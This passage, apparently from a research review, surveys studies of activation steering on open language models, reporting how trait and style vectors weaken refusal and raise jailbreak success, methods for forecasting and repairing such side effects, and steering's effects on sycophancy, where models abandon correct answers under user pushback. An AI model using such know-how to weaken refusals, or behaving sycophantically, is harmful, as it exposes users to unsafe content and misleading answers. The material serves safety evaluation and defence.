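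Goyal and Daumé tested all three on steering meant to reduce false refusals, using five methods and four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. In the main experiment, every method accounted for requests that the model should refuse, either by including refusals of harmful requests among the examples or by separating false refusals from justified ones. The attack test combined 100 harmful requests with 25 known attack prompts, giving 2,500 cases.

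The table shows the results for the simplest method, which subtracts average activations. Helpfulness is the share of harmless but dangerous-sounding requests that the model answered. The safety scores run from 0 to 1, and higher scores mean less harmful replies.

| Model | Helpfulness | Safety, plain requests | Safety, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 → 0.92 | 0.97 → 0.93 | 0.55 → 0.27 |
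| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.84 → 0.94 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 0.60 → 0.44 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.68 → 1.00 | 0.95 → 0.87 | 0.92 → 0.77 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.63 → 0.81 | 0.92 → 0.96 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

General knowledge and fluency mostly held up, and safety on plain requests changed little in most cases, but safety under attack fell in every model with every method. Gemma's safety score on plain requests improved, so a developer who ran only the ordinary refusal test would have reported that steering made the model both more helpful and safer.

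A simplified example shows how this can happen. Suppose a model gives each request a danger score and refuses anything above 5. A plain harmful request scores 9. A disguised version of it scores 6, and so does a harmless question about making a prop knife for a play. A developer wants the model to answer the prop question and adds a vector that lowers every score by 2. The plain harmful request now scores 7, so the model still refuses it. The prop question and the disguised request both score 4, so the model answers both.

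Real models have no single score of this kind, but Goyal and Daumé's measurements are consistent with this explanation. Inside the models, harmful requests with attack text resembled harmless requests much more than plain harmful requests did. The tuning may also have contributed, because they chose the steering strength that best balanced answering harmless requests with refusing plain harmful ones. This favoured settings that would pass the plain test.

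Xiong and colleagues had more success with a similar precaution. They built a compliance vector from 50 harmless requests paired with helpful answers and 50 harmful ones paired with refusals. On Llama-3, attacks succeeded 5% of the time with plain requests and 76% with an adaptive attack, close to the unsteered model's 4% and 73%. With the ordinary compliance vector, the rates were 36% and 93%. But this was a preliminary test on one model that had almost no false refusals to remove. Goyal and Daumé found safety losses under attack in all four of their models despite such precautions, so steered models still need to be tested under attack even when the examples include refusals.

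### When steering makes a model safer

Some steering vectors lower the attack success rate, but often because they make the model refuse more requests of all kinds. In Li and colleagues' audit, for example, a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights lowered the attack success rate, but in the Qwen models it also sharply increased refusals of harmless requests.

Deliberately steering a model towards refusal also makes it less likely to answer harmless requests in full. In *OPIUM*, Aravindan, Rastogi and colleagues (2026) added a refusal vector to Qwen2.5-7B, which cut the attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 32.5% to 14.1%. The share of harmless but sensitive requests that the model answered in full also fell, from 56.3% to 38.4%. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) found that steering by a model's preferences among tasks can also make it refuse more or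 less often.

The largest safety gains came from combining steering with fine-tuning. In preventative steering, developers add a vector for an unwanted trait while they fine-tune the model and remove it afterwards. Because the vector already supplies the trait during training, the weights should learn less of it. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on data that encouraged hallucination, with and without the vector. At the highest strength, preventative steering cut attack success on HarmBench from 72.3% to 4.4% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 61.0% to 22.0% for Llama-3.1-8B. It reduced hallucination much less.

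Much of that gain probably came from offsetting damage done by the hallucination data. That data appears to have weakened refusals, since Llama's attack success rate was only 8.2% after fine-tuning on sycophancy data without steering. The result shows that steering can protect a safeguard during harmful training, but not that it would improve a model that already refuses well.

### Different tests, different verdicts

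Nearly all of these results depend on automated judges, which can disagree badly. Xiong and colleagues used two of them to measure refusals of harmful questions. The compliance vector lowered Llama-3's refusal rate from 25% to 11% by one judge's scores (14 points) and from 86% to 30% by the other's (56 points). The JSON vector lowered refusal rates across the three models by 2 to 15 points with one judge and 3 to 5 with the other. The evidence is therefore fairly consistent that a formatting vector weakens refusals, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

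Audit results also depend on which requests are used. Aravindan and colleagues found that a corrigibility vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on plain HarmBench requests from 28.7% to 45.0%. Li and Kasneci steered the same model towards the same trait, and the rate on plain JailbreakBench requests rose by one percentage point from a baseline of 2.4%. The groups used different requests and judges, and their vectors and settings may have differed too, so neither figure measures the model's safety in general. Tang and colleagues found that results varied by benchmark even within a single experiment. After preventative steering for sycophancy, the 14B Qwen model looked unchanged on HarmBench, slightly safer on a second benchmark and clearly less safe on a third, where unsafe answers rose from 42% to 59%. They ran each setting once, so some of that variation may be noise.

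The audits by Li, Xiong, Goyal and their colleagues are also limited by the models they tested, which date from 2023 and 2024 and have at most 32 billion parameters. Newer models' refusals may be harder to weaken, and commercial services often add filters outside the model, which these audits didn't test. The results therefore can't be used to estimate a current assistant's failure rate, but they are a reason to test current assistants, especially since the larger Qwen models reacted more strongly to steering.

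None of these audits used a vector made from a real user's history, which is their largest gap for personalization. A vector like StyleVector's mixes many habits, any of which might affect refusals, and the effect could differ between users. The audits also compare steered models only with unsteered ones, so they don't show whether a written request for brevity would have been safer than the conciseness vector.

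## Measurements inside the model: why harmless steering can weaken refusal

The conciseness vector in the previous section made a model easier to attack, even though brevity has nothing to do with harmful requests. The simplest explanation is that the vector points partly away from the model's refusal direction, so adding it makes refusal less likely. Overlap between the two directions closely predicted the damage in one set of experiments but failed to predict changes in refusal in another.

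### How overlap could weaken refusal

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on harmful and harmless requests and record the residual stream at the last token of each. At a given layer, the direction is

r = (average for harmful requests) − (average for harmless requests).

Li and colleagues used 128 requests of each kind. They computed a candidate direction at each layer and kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

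Cosine similarity measures how far a steering vector v points the same way as r:

cos(v, r) = (v · r) / (‖v‖ ‖r‖).

Here v · r is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A negative value means adding v pushes the activations away from refusal.

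As a toy example, take an imaginary model with three numbers per token, which track refusal, brevity and casual tone. Its refusal direction and a steering vector for brevity are

r = (1, 0, 0) and v = (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3).

The cosine is about −0.3. The refusal score is the activation's component along r, and the model refuses any request that scores at least 1.5. A disguised harmful request scores 2.0, so the model refuses it. Adding the vector at α = 2 changes the score to

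2.0 + 2 × (−0.3) = 1.4,

and the model answers. A plain harmful request that scored 4.0 would fall to 3.4, and the model would still refuse it.

An engineer could try to prevent this by removing the part of v that lies along r. When r has length 1, the calculation is

v′ = v − (v · r)r = (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3) + 0.3 × (1, 0, 0) = (0, 0.9, 0.3).

Adding 2v′ leaves the refusal score at 2.0 and increases brevity by 1.8, as before. If real models worked this way, a provider could check a vector with one calculation and repair it with another.

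### Evidence that overlap predicts the damage

Li and colleagues tested the explanation on the nine trait vectors from their audit. For each vector, they calculated how much the attack success rate changed per unit of steering strength:

(rate at α = 1.5 − rate at α = −1.5) / 3.

They then fitted a straight line for each model to predict this change from the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction. The table shows how much of the variation between vectors each line explained. The main analysis used disguise A, one of the two fixed disguises.

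| Model | Disguise A | Disguise B | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2% | 88% | 66% |
| Llama-2 7B | 87% | 94% | 90% |
| Gemma 7B | 87% | 64% | 85% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85% | 88% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91% | 98% | 61% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 88% | 91% | 84% |

With disguise A, overlap explained at least 85% of the variation in five models and almost none in Qwen2.5-3B. This exception is probably weak evidence about small models in general, because steering changed Qwen2.5-3B's attack success rate under disguise A by only 1.4 percentage points on average, which left little variation to explain. Under disguise B, the same model fitted the pattern well.

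The direction of the effect also matched the explanation. The vectors that raised attack success in the audit pointed away from refusal, and those that lowered it pointed towards refusal. The self-awareness vector, which pointed away from refusal, also reduced refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models.

These percentages are imprecise because each is based on only nine vectors. The 87% in the table corresponds to a correlation of −0.93, for which a standard 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.70 to −0.99. Overlap could explain anywhere from roughly half to nearly all of the variation among similar vectors.

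The lines were steeper in larger models. A vector whose cosine was 0.1 lower than another's raised attack success under disguise A by about 4 more points per unit of strength in Llama-2 7B, and by about 19 more in Qwen2.5-32B. Li and colleagues conclude that larger models are more sensitive to overlap. But cosine similarity ignores a vector's length, and a longer vector pushes the activations further at the same α. Li and Kasneci used smaller strengths when training their repair for Qwen2.5-14B because its activations were larger at the steering layer, so longer vectors may account for some of the difference.

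### Removing the overlap fixes only part of the problem

The correlation doesn't prove that overlap causes the damage, so Li and colleagues also removed the overlap by subtracting the component along r from each steering vector, as in the toy example. When they repeated the attacks, the average change in attack success shrank by only 11% to 25%, depending on the model. For Qwen2.5-14B under disguise A, the average change fell from 20.6 points to 17.4.

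Overlap with this one direction, r, therefore predicts much more of the damage than it causes. Vectors that point away from r probably have something else in common that also weakens refusal. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) found several directions that influence refusal and showed that even directions at right angles can affect one another as the model processes them. Li and colleagues add that later layers may recreate a push against refusal after an engineer has removed it from the vector.

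To see the difficulty, suppose that later layers in the toy example treat a casual tone as a sign that a request is harmless, and lower the refusal score by one point for every point of casualness. The original vector now lowers the score by 0.6 points directly and by another 0.6 through its casual tone, to 0.8. The repaired vector v′ has no overlap with r, but it still adds 0.6 to casualness, so the score falls to 1.4 and the model answers the request.

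### A larger study finds no such link

In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong and colleagues examined a much wider range of behaviours, 67 in all, including asking clarifying questions, using humour, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. They built a vector for each behaviour from about 50 pairs of prompts, with one prompt in each pair expressing the behaviour and the other suppressing it. With each vector, Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B answered 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths, producing about 128,000 replies per model. Another language model scored every reply on all 67 behaviours. The analysis used only the vectors that reliably changed their own target behaviour, which left 52 for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B.

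In 33% to 50% of the tested pairs of behaviours, steering one measurably changed the other. The typical change in these pairs was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4. Adding a random vector changed scores by only about 0.007 points, so disturbing the activations does not by itself explain the side effects.

One pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation. Vectors that made replies more elaborate also increased examples, explanations and unrequested suggestions, while vectors for terse replies reduced all three. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards minimal answers lowered the scores for examples by 0.92 points and for unrequested suggestions by 0.90. The user who wants short replies asked for some of this, but she might also lose a useful suggestion, such as to have her brakes checked.

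Similarity between vectors explained little of the variation in these effects. Ong and colleagues left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line to the rest and used it to predict the missing effects. Cosine similarity explained 6% of the variation in Gemma-3-4B, 1% in Gemma-3-12B and 19% in Qwen2.5-7B. No adjusted version of it explained more than 23% in any model.

The result for refusal conflicts more directly with the overlap explanation, which predicts that vectors pointing towards refusal should increase it. The correlation between overlap and the measured effect on refusal should then be clearly positive, but it was −0.22, −0.13 and −0.11 in the three models. The upper limits of the 95% confidence intervals were +0.06, +0.15 and +0.19. The data therefore rule out a moderate link in the expected direction, but a weak one is still possible.

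### Why similarity misses one-way effects

Part of the problem is that cosine similarity is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction whichever of the two behaviours the engineer steers. Real side effects often depend on which one is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, but steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Perhaps a thorough answer has room to mention doubts, while an answer that dwells on them covers less of the topic.

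Among the pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. Any symmetric measure must get the sign wrong for one of the two effects in each of these opposite-sign pairs.

Asymmetry can't fully explain why cosine similarity failed, though. For most pairs, the effect had the same sign whichever behaviour was steered, and cosine similarity still predicted it poorly. Asymmetry also doesn't explain the result for refusal. That test measured only how each vector affected refusal, not how steering refusal affected the other behaviours, so a symmetric measure could in principle have succeeded.

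### Can both results be right?

The two groups measured different things. The table compares their tests on Qwen2.5-7B, the one model they share.

| | Li and colleagues | Ong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vectors | 9, from answers to multiple-choice questions | 46, from prompts that express or suppress a behaviour |
| Refusal direction | harmful requests minus harmless ones | apparently, prompts for strict refusal minus prompts for lenient refusal |
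| Steering layer | 19 of 28 | 13 of 28 |
| Test prompts | 100 harmful requests, plain and disguised | 96 varied prompts, 16 of them borderline |
| Outcome | share of unsafe answers | judged strictness of refusal |

Both studies tested Qwen2.5-7B, so a difference between models can't explain the conflict. Disguised requests can't explain it either, because the correlation between overlap and attack success in this model was −0.96 on plain requests, which implies a strong positive correlation between overlap and refusal. Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Even with only nine vectors, the confidence interval for the correlation with refusal starts at about 0.8, far above the upper end of the other study's interval, +0.19.

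The prompts and the outcome measure are more promising explanations. Ong and colleagues averaged each effect over all 96 prompts, and 80 of those were tasks such as fixing code, writing a scene or calming an angry customer, where a model has little reason to refuse. A vector could seriously weaken refusal of harmful requests and barely change that average. The strictness score also rises when a model adds heavy caveats, but such a reply can still contain unsafe information.

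The choice of vectors could matter too. Some of the traits Li and colleagues studied, such as sycophancy and survival instinct, may be unusually closely tied to refusal, while most of the behaviours Ong and colleagues studied are everyday features of an assistant's replies. Ong and colleagues' refusal direction also seems to represent how strictly the model was prompted to refuse, which may differ from how it separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

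These differences could reconcile the papers, but neither group tested whether they do. A direct test would measure both attack success and judged strictness for one set of vectors, using both versions of the refusal direction. Until someone runs it, a provider could reasonably treat strong negative overlap as a warning, but shouldn't treat low overlap as evidence of safety. In personalization, a user's style vector probably resembles the everyday behaviours in the larger study, but the outcome that matters most for safety is the attack success rate, which the smaller study measured.

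### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues propose a forecast that accounts for what later layers do to a steering vector. It requires the model's weights and 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies that another language model has scored for each behaviour.

1. For each behaviour, software learns a probe, a list of numbers that predicts the behaviour's score from the activations at a later layer.
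2. It also learns a matrix W that predicts the later layer's activations from those at the steering layer, four or five layers earlier.
3. To forecast how steering behaviour i will affect behaviour j, it multiplies the steering vector vᵢ by W and compares the result with the probe pⱼ:

forecast = (Wvᵢ) · pⱼ.

A positive result predicts an increase in the affected behaviour, and a negative result predicts a decrease. The forecast for how steering behaviour A changes behaviour B can differ from the forecast for the reverse, because the method represents the steered behaviour with a vector and the affected behaviour with a probe.

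In the modified toy example, W would subtract casualness from the refusal number, turning v′ = (0, 0.9, 0.3) into (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3). With a refusal probe of (1, 0, 0), the forecast is −0.3, which correctly predicts less refusal. The cosine similarity between v′ and the probe is zero, which predicts no effect.

In the real models, the forecast gave the right direction for 68% of its largest predicted effects (the top tenth) in Gemma-3-4B, 78% in Gemma-3-12B and 71% in Qwen2.5-7B. Always guessing the more common direction would have been right 50% to 58% of the time. Plain cosine similarity did nearly as well on its own top tenth, with 66%, 75% and 67%, and the differences between the two methods were too small to distinguish from chance. The forecast was better at ranking all of a vector's side effects, with average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39, compared with 0.14 to 0.28 for cosine similarity.

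The top tenth of the forecast's predictions included only 18% to 23% of the largest side effects, although the predicted direction was right for at least 90% of these. How easily a behaviour is disturbed in general predicted the size of an effect better than the forecast did.

Once W and the probes have been learned, a forecast for another user's vector takes only a few multiplications, so a provider with many users could use it to decide which behaviours to test first. The forecast couldn't replace a safety audit. The study did not test resistance to attacks or try the forecast on vectors made from users' own writing.

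### Repairing a steering vector

Li and Kasneci take a different approach, which doesn't require knowing the refusal direction in advance. Their method, CAST (constrained ablation for safe steering), learns which direction to remove from a particular steering vector. If u is the learned direction, with length 1, the repaired vector is

v* = v − (v · u)u,

which the software then stretches back to the length of v. Training chooses u by balancing three losses, which are measures of what the repaired vector does wrong:

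- The *safety loss* rises when steering makes refusal words such as "cannot" less likely at the start of replies to harmful requests, compared with the unsteered model.
- The *effect loss* rises when the repaired vector's replies differ from those of the original vector on prompts that bring out the intended trait.
- The *false refusal loss* rises when steering makes refusal words more likely on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

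The software minimizes the safety loss while trying to keep the other two within limits, εₑ for the effect and ε_f for false refusals:

L_safety + λₑ(L_effect − εₑ) + λ_f(L_false refusal − ε_f).

The weights λₑ and λ_f adjust during training. If the repair breaks a limit, the matching weight grows until the repair is back within that limit. If the repair is well within the limit, the weight shrinks, and training puts more emphasis on safety. Li and Kasneci set ε_f to zero, so the repair was not supposed to add any false refusals.

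In the modified toy example, the best direction to remove combines refusal and casual tone: u = (1, 0, −1)/√2. Removing it turns (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3) into (0, 0.9, 0), which preserves both the refusal score and the brevity. In a real model, none of the numbers has a label, so training has to find such a combination.

### How well the repair worked

The table lists the two ways of removing a direction alongside attack success rates from Li and Kasneci's audit, averaged over the same three traits and seven tests at α = 1.

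| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vector | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Standard refusal direction removed | 33.6% | 18.8% | 10.8% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

Removing the standard refusal direction undid nearly half of the damage in Qwen2.5-14B but only about an eighth in Qwen2.5-7B. Removing the learned direction brought Llama-3.1-8B close to its original rate and made both Qwen models harder to attack than they were without steering. The benefit extended to three adaptive attacks that training did not include and to strengths up to 1.5, although training used no more than 0.5.

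In open-ended replies, the repaired vectors had on average 105% of the original vectors' effect in Qwen2.5-7B, 113% in Llama-3.1-8B and 88% in Qwen2.5-14B. False refusals of ordinary requests hardly changed. On harmless requests that sound dangerous, the repair raised Llama's false refusal rate by 3 to 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors at α = 1, back to about the unsteered level.

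After repair, the attack success rate averaged over the three traits was never more than 5 points above the unsteered rate for any model, strength or attack. But with the corrigibility vector alone at α = 1.5, Llama's rate was still 7.1 points above the unsteered rate on plain requests and as much as 12.5 points above it under one attack. The original vector had raised those rates by 43.7 and 47.2 points, so the repair removed most of the increase but did not fully restore the safeguard.

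Li and Kasneci also steered Llama with the corrigibility vector without either limit. Attack success fell slightly below the unsteered rate, but false refusals rose by 50 points, and the trait score fell by 4.2 points on a ten-point scale instead of rising by 1.7. An evaluator who measured only attack success would have judged this the best result. The full method kept the trait and added no false refusals, but it raised attack success by 1.6 points.

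### What the repair reveals about the cause

Li and Kasneci argue that a steering vector has a component that harms safety and is largely separate from the component that produces the intended trait. The trait's effects were preserved when the harmful component was removed, which supports this separation. But removing a purely harmful component should only return the attack success rate to the model's original level, and in Qwen2.5-7B the rate fell well below that.

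Another explanation is possible under the formula, because removing a direction can also add a push towards refusal. In the toy example, removing a slightly tilted direction turns (−0.3, 0.9, 0.3) into about (0.1, 0.85, 0.3), whose refusal number is positive. The safety loss favours such solutions because it keeps falling as refusal becomes more likely than in the unsteered model. So the repair probably adds some caution as well as removing harm.

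Removing one direction can work well even if several directions influence refusal. However many directions an engineer removes from a single vector, the part removed is itself one vector, so removing one well-chosen direction always gives the same result. Li and Kasneci tried removing two, four or eight directions and found no better balance between safety and the intended trait. This finding doesn't show that refusal is simple, and any differences in their comparison must come from how training searched for a solution.

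### From three traits to many users

The repair also worked on the conciseness vector. In Qwen2.5-7B, the original vector raised average attack success by 8.0 points, while the repaired vector lowered it by 12.3 points and shortened replies slightly more. False refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by 0.8 points.

Repairing a vector for every user would take a lot of GPU time. Li and Kasneci took about 90 minutes on a data-centre GPU to repair each vector in the two smaller models and 120 minutes in Qwen2.5-14B. At 90 minutes each, repairing vectors for 1,000 users would take 1,500 GPU hours. StyleVector builds a user's vector in only seconds, and FleetPilot computes a new direction for every query, which would leave no time for such a repair.

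A single repair that works for every vector would take much less work than learning one for each, but the evidence that this is possible is mixed. The directions learned for different traits were related, with cosine similarities from 0.24 to 0.84. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions for their three main traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector. Steering then raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success by 4.7 points instead of 10.6. Removing a direction learned specifically for the sycophancy vector lowered attack success to 5.5 points below the unsteered rate.

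No one has yet tested the repair on a vector made from a real user's history. Such a vector might lack a clear target trait, which would make it harder to choose prompts for the effect loss. The tests also did not include models above 14 billion parameters or combinations of vectors. Training protected refusal and the intended trait, but no loss covered honesty or resistance to flattery. The repaired sycophancy vector increased measured sycophancy slightly more than the original did. Li and Kasneci count this as success because sycophancy was the intended trait, but a provider would need a separate safeguard against sycophancy.

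## Tests of honesty and sycophancy under steering

A steered model can mislead its user even if it still refuses every harmful request. It might repeat a popular myth, invent a detail, or drop a correct answer because the user objects. Researchers often group these failures under honesty, but steering can reduce one while leaving another unchanged or making it worse.

### Four things that honesty tests measure

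Honesty tests cover at least four behaviours:

- *Factual accuracy* means giving the true answer, which TruthfulQA tests.
- *Invention* means stating made-up details as fact. PreciseWikiQA looks for it with narrow questions drawn from Wikipedia.
- *Admission of uncertainty* means saying so when the answer isn't available. One part of a test called FaithEval supplies a passage with the key information missing, and the model should decline to answer.
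- *Holding firm* means keeping a correct answer when the user objects but gives no good reason.

Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* that a model can answer correctly but abandon the answer when challenged. They put TruthfulQA questions to Gemma-3-4B, then expressed mild doubt about each answer. The model kept a correct answer on 31% of the questions and changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 21%, so it abandoned about two in five of its correct answers.

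Steering along a "truthful" direction from earlier research made both the first and second answers more accurate, but the model abandoned correct answers as often as before. Steering against a sycophancy direction made the model abandon fewer correct answers but hardly changed its accuracy. A system prompt telling Gemma to be truthful raised the accuracy of its first answers from 52.4% to 62.8%, but the rate at which it abandoned correct answers stayed at 40.7%.

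The steering location also mattered. In Llama-3.2-3B, steering a few attention heads (the separate units of an attention layer) cut the abandonment rate from 51.7% to 25.0%. Steering the residual stream cut it only to 44.2%, about the same as adding random directions elsewhere in the model. In Gemma, steering the attention heads lowered the rate to 34.4%. The percentages are consistent with a test of about 164 questions, so Gemma's improvement amounts to roughly four answers and could be chance.

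### SteeringSafety and its measure of side effects

The broadest test of side effects is a benchmark that Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2026) describe in *SteeringSafety*. It uses 18 datasets to cover nine "perspectives" on safety:

- refusal of harmful requests
- explicit bias, such as agreeing with hateful statements
- implicit bias, such as relying on stereotypes
- intrinsic hallucination, which means contradicting or going beyond a supplied text
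- extrinsic hallucination, which means inventing facts
- social behaviours, including sycophancy and encouraging users to keep chatting
- reasoning
- epistemic integrity, which combines TruthfulQA with a test of whether the model distorts a text it rewrites
- normative judgement, which covers everyday morality and political views

In their main experiments, Siu and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with five methods. Three methods add a direction to the activations, and two remove or reset the activations' component along one. The researchers steered the models to reduce each type of hallucination and bias, and separately to suppress refusal. Each time, they measured the effect on the other perspectives.

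They call the unintended change *entanglement* and calculate it as

E = √[(1/n) Σ (s′ − s)²],

where s is the original score on a dataset, s′ is the score with steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the steered perspective. Squaring prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. If one score falls by 6 points and another rises by 8, the average change is only +1, but E is √[(36 + 64)/2], or about 7.1.

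The table gives the entanglement in percentage points across the three models. The percentage in brackets is the share of the squared change that was harmful. The table omits political views because neither direction of change counts as harm.

| Perspective affected | Reducing hallucination | Reducing bias | Suppressing refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.8 (70%) | 0.7 (87%) | – |
| Hallucination | – | 2.2 (52%) | 3.2 (72%) |
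| Bias | 2.9 (83%) | – | 2.8 (88%) |
| Social behaviours | 4.2 (62%) | 3.7 (67%) | 12.9 (99%) |
| Reasoning | 1.1 (91%) | 0.8 (85%) | 0.9 (93%) |
| Epistemic integrity | 3.1 (61%) | 3.1 (76%) | 6.6 (30%) |
| Normative judgement | 6.9 (90%) | 3.4 (93%) | 9.7 (92%) |

Suppressing refusal had the largest side effects. It made the models more sycophantic and more likely to prolong conversations, and individual social behaviours worsened by as much as 76%. Epistemic integrity mostly improved under the same steering, so a good score on it is weak evidence of low sycophancy.

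Siu and colleagues warn that removing refusal is a special use of steering, and that their results for it are not a claim about helpful steering. The columns on hallucination and bias are more relevant to a provider that wants to personalize a model, and their averages are much smaller.

A small average change can include large changes in particular models. Steering against hallucination shifted agreement with political statements by up to 28% to the left or 25% to the right, depending on the model. Steering against intrinsic hallucination also made Llama more biased and partly undid its refusals. This happened even with conditional steering, which applies the steering direction only to prompts that resemble the intended ones. Reasoning hardly changed in any of the experiments.

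The sycophancy results are less precise than the others. They come from 110 prompts, with GPT-4o as the judge, and Siu and colleagues advise reading them as trends. The models could also write only 64 tokens per reply, so a reply that opened with praise might have been cut off before it corrected the user, and so looked sycophantic. No dataset includes challenges to a correct answer, and no experiment steered the models towards warmth or agreeableness.

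### Separating false agreement, true agreement and praise

A steering vector that makes an assistant warmer may also make it agree with users when they are wrong. In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) tested whether this behaviour can be steered separately from praise and from agreement with users who are right, both of which are acceptable in a warm assistant.

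The researchers used simple arithmetic and factual questions that the model answered correctly when asked neutrally. In each prompt, a user proposed either the right answer or a wrong one. A reply that repeated the wrong answer counted as *sycophantic agreement*, and one that repeated the right answer counted as *genuine agreement*. The researchers also added exaggerated compliments to some replies to represent *sycophantic praise*, then computed a steering vector for each behaviour.

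In the early layers of Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25, the similarity had fallen to about 0.07. The praise direction had low similarity to both at every layer.

Steering mainly changed the behaviour it was meant to change. The table shows the average change in that behaviour across layers, in percentage points, followed by the largest change in either of the other two.

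| Behaviour steered | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 / 1.0 | 10.4 / 1.5 | 7.1 / 0.6 |
| Genuine agreement | 8.7 / 0.4 | 4.1 / 0.2 | 7.6 / 2.2 |
| Sycophantic praise | 9.3 / 0.4 | 3.9 / 0.0 | 38.8 / 7.9 |

The separation was weaker on harder tests. On TruthfulQA questions that included a user's suggested answer, the vector for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour 4.5 times as much as the others, compared with about 16 times in the simple tests on the same model. In longer conversations, the same vector made the model give in to a false belief 0.26 turns earlier on a scale of 0 to 5, compared with 0.02 turns earlier for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors had similar effects on how often the model changed its position. Vennemeyer and colleagues had no realistic test of praise, which is the behaviour closest to warmth.

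A cruder vector does not separate the two kinds of agreement. *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) subtracted Llama-3-8B's average activations when it agreed from those when it disagreed, then added the difference to the model's activations to reduce sycophancy. Buchan tested for sycophancy by giving the model both sides of a question. A model that agrees that cats are better than dogs, and also that dogs are better than cats, is probably just agreeing with the user.

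The vector reduced agreement on such topics by 89%. It also reduced agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14% or 20%, depending on how Buchan averaged the results. The usual test would not have shown this second drop because it presents only false statements, and the model already rejected nearly all of those.

The two studies are compatible. Vennemeyer and colleagues labelled each example by whether the user was right, whereas Buchan deliberately combined all kinds of agreement in one vector. Buchan also steered at layer 8 of 32, and Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the two kinds of agreement become distinct only in later layers. An ordinary steering vector may therefore mix the two kinds even though they can be separated.

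### Role vectors that reduce sycophancy

A vector made for another purpose can also change sycophancy. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) took vectors for general roles from an existing library and added them to Gemma 2 27B and Qwen 3 32B. Each vector was the difference between the model's activations when playing a role and when acting as its usual assistant. They then asked philosophical questions in which the user stated an opinion, and measured how strongly the model preferred the answer that matched it.

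Three critical roles (Skeptic, Judge and Devil's Advocate) reduced this preference in both models. Their average effect was 68% as large as that of a purpose-built sycophancy vector in Gemma and 98% as large in Qwen. These percentages measure changes in the model's preference between two answers, not how often its answer changed. In Qwen, the purpose-built vector cut the share of sycophantic answers by 20.9 percentage points, while the three roles cut it by an average of 13.0 and the Judge vector by only 4.4. In Gemma, the roles cut it by 9.2 points, slightly more than the purpose-built vector's 8.9.

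Some of the effect in Qwen may not come from the roles. Random vectors of the same length also reduced its preference for agreement, by 0.76 on average, compared with 1.70 to 2.27 for the role vectors. Random vectors had little effect in Gemma, so the evidence that the roles cause the effect is stronger there.

Kelkar and colleagues also checked whether the role vectors made Qwen reject true statements. They tested 16 claims, half of them true and half false, and Qwen gave the right fact for all 16 with the Skeptic vector, with the Judge vector and without steering. This is encouraging but weak evidence that accuracy survives, since a model with a 17% error rate would have about a 5% chance of a perfect score. The claims were also easy (one was about whether water is a chemical element), and an AI reviewer graded the answers knowing which vector had produced them.

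In Gemma, the vectors for Peacekeeper, Pacifist and Collaborator, the roles nearest to "agreeable", had small and inconsistent effects on sycophancy, although their names suggest they should have increased it. The test was not fair in Qwen, because the model already gave the sycophantic answer 84% of the time, the Pacifist vector made its text incoherent, and the researchers ended up steering away from the other two roles instead of towards them.

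Other work gives more reason for concern. Kelkar and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai that found correlations of up to 0.87 between a role-played persona's agreeableness and its sycophancy. *Sycophancy as compositions of Atomic Psychometric Traits* (2025) predicts that adding a vector with an agreeableness component will make a model agree more often, especially with emotionally charged statements. But the correlations come from role-play, not steering, and the prediction still needs to be tested.

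### Facts and opinions in different models

Agreeing with a user's taste in music is less serious than agreeing with a false claim about medicine, so a provider might accept a vector that makes the model more agreeable about opinions if it doesn't also make the model agree with false claims. Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that separating the two may be possible in one model and much harder in another.

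One study used conversations in which the assistant corrected a false claim or took a neutral position on an opinion, and the user then pushed back. For each type of conversation, a steering vector was computed from replies in which the assistant gave in and replies in which it did not. The cosine similarity between the factual and opinion vectors was +0.84 in Gemma-3-12B and −0.11 in Llama-3.1-8B.

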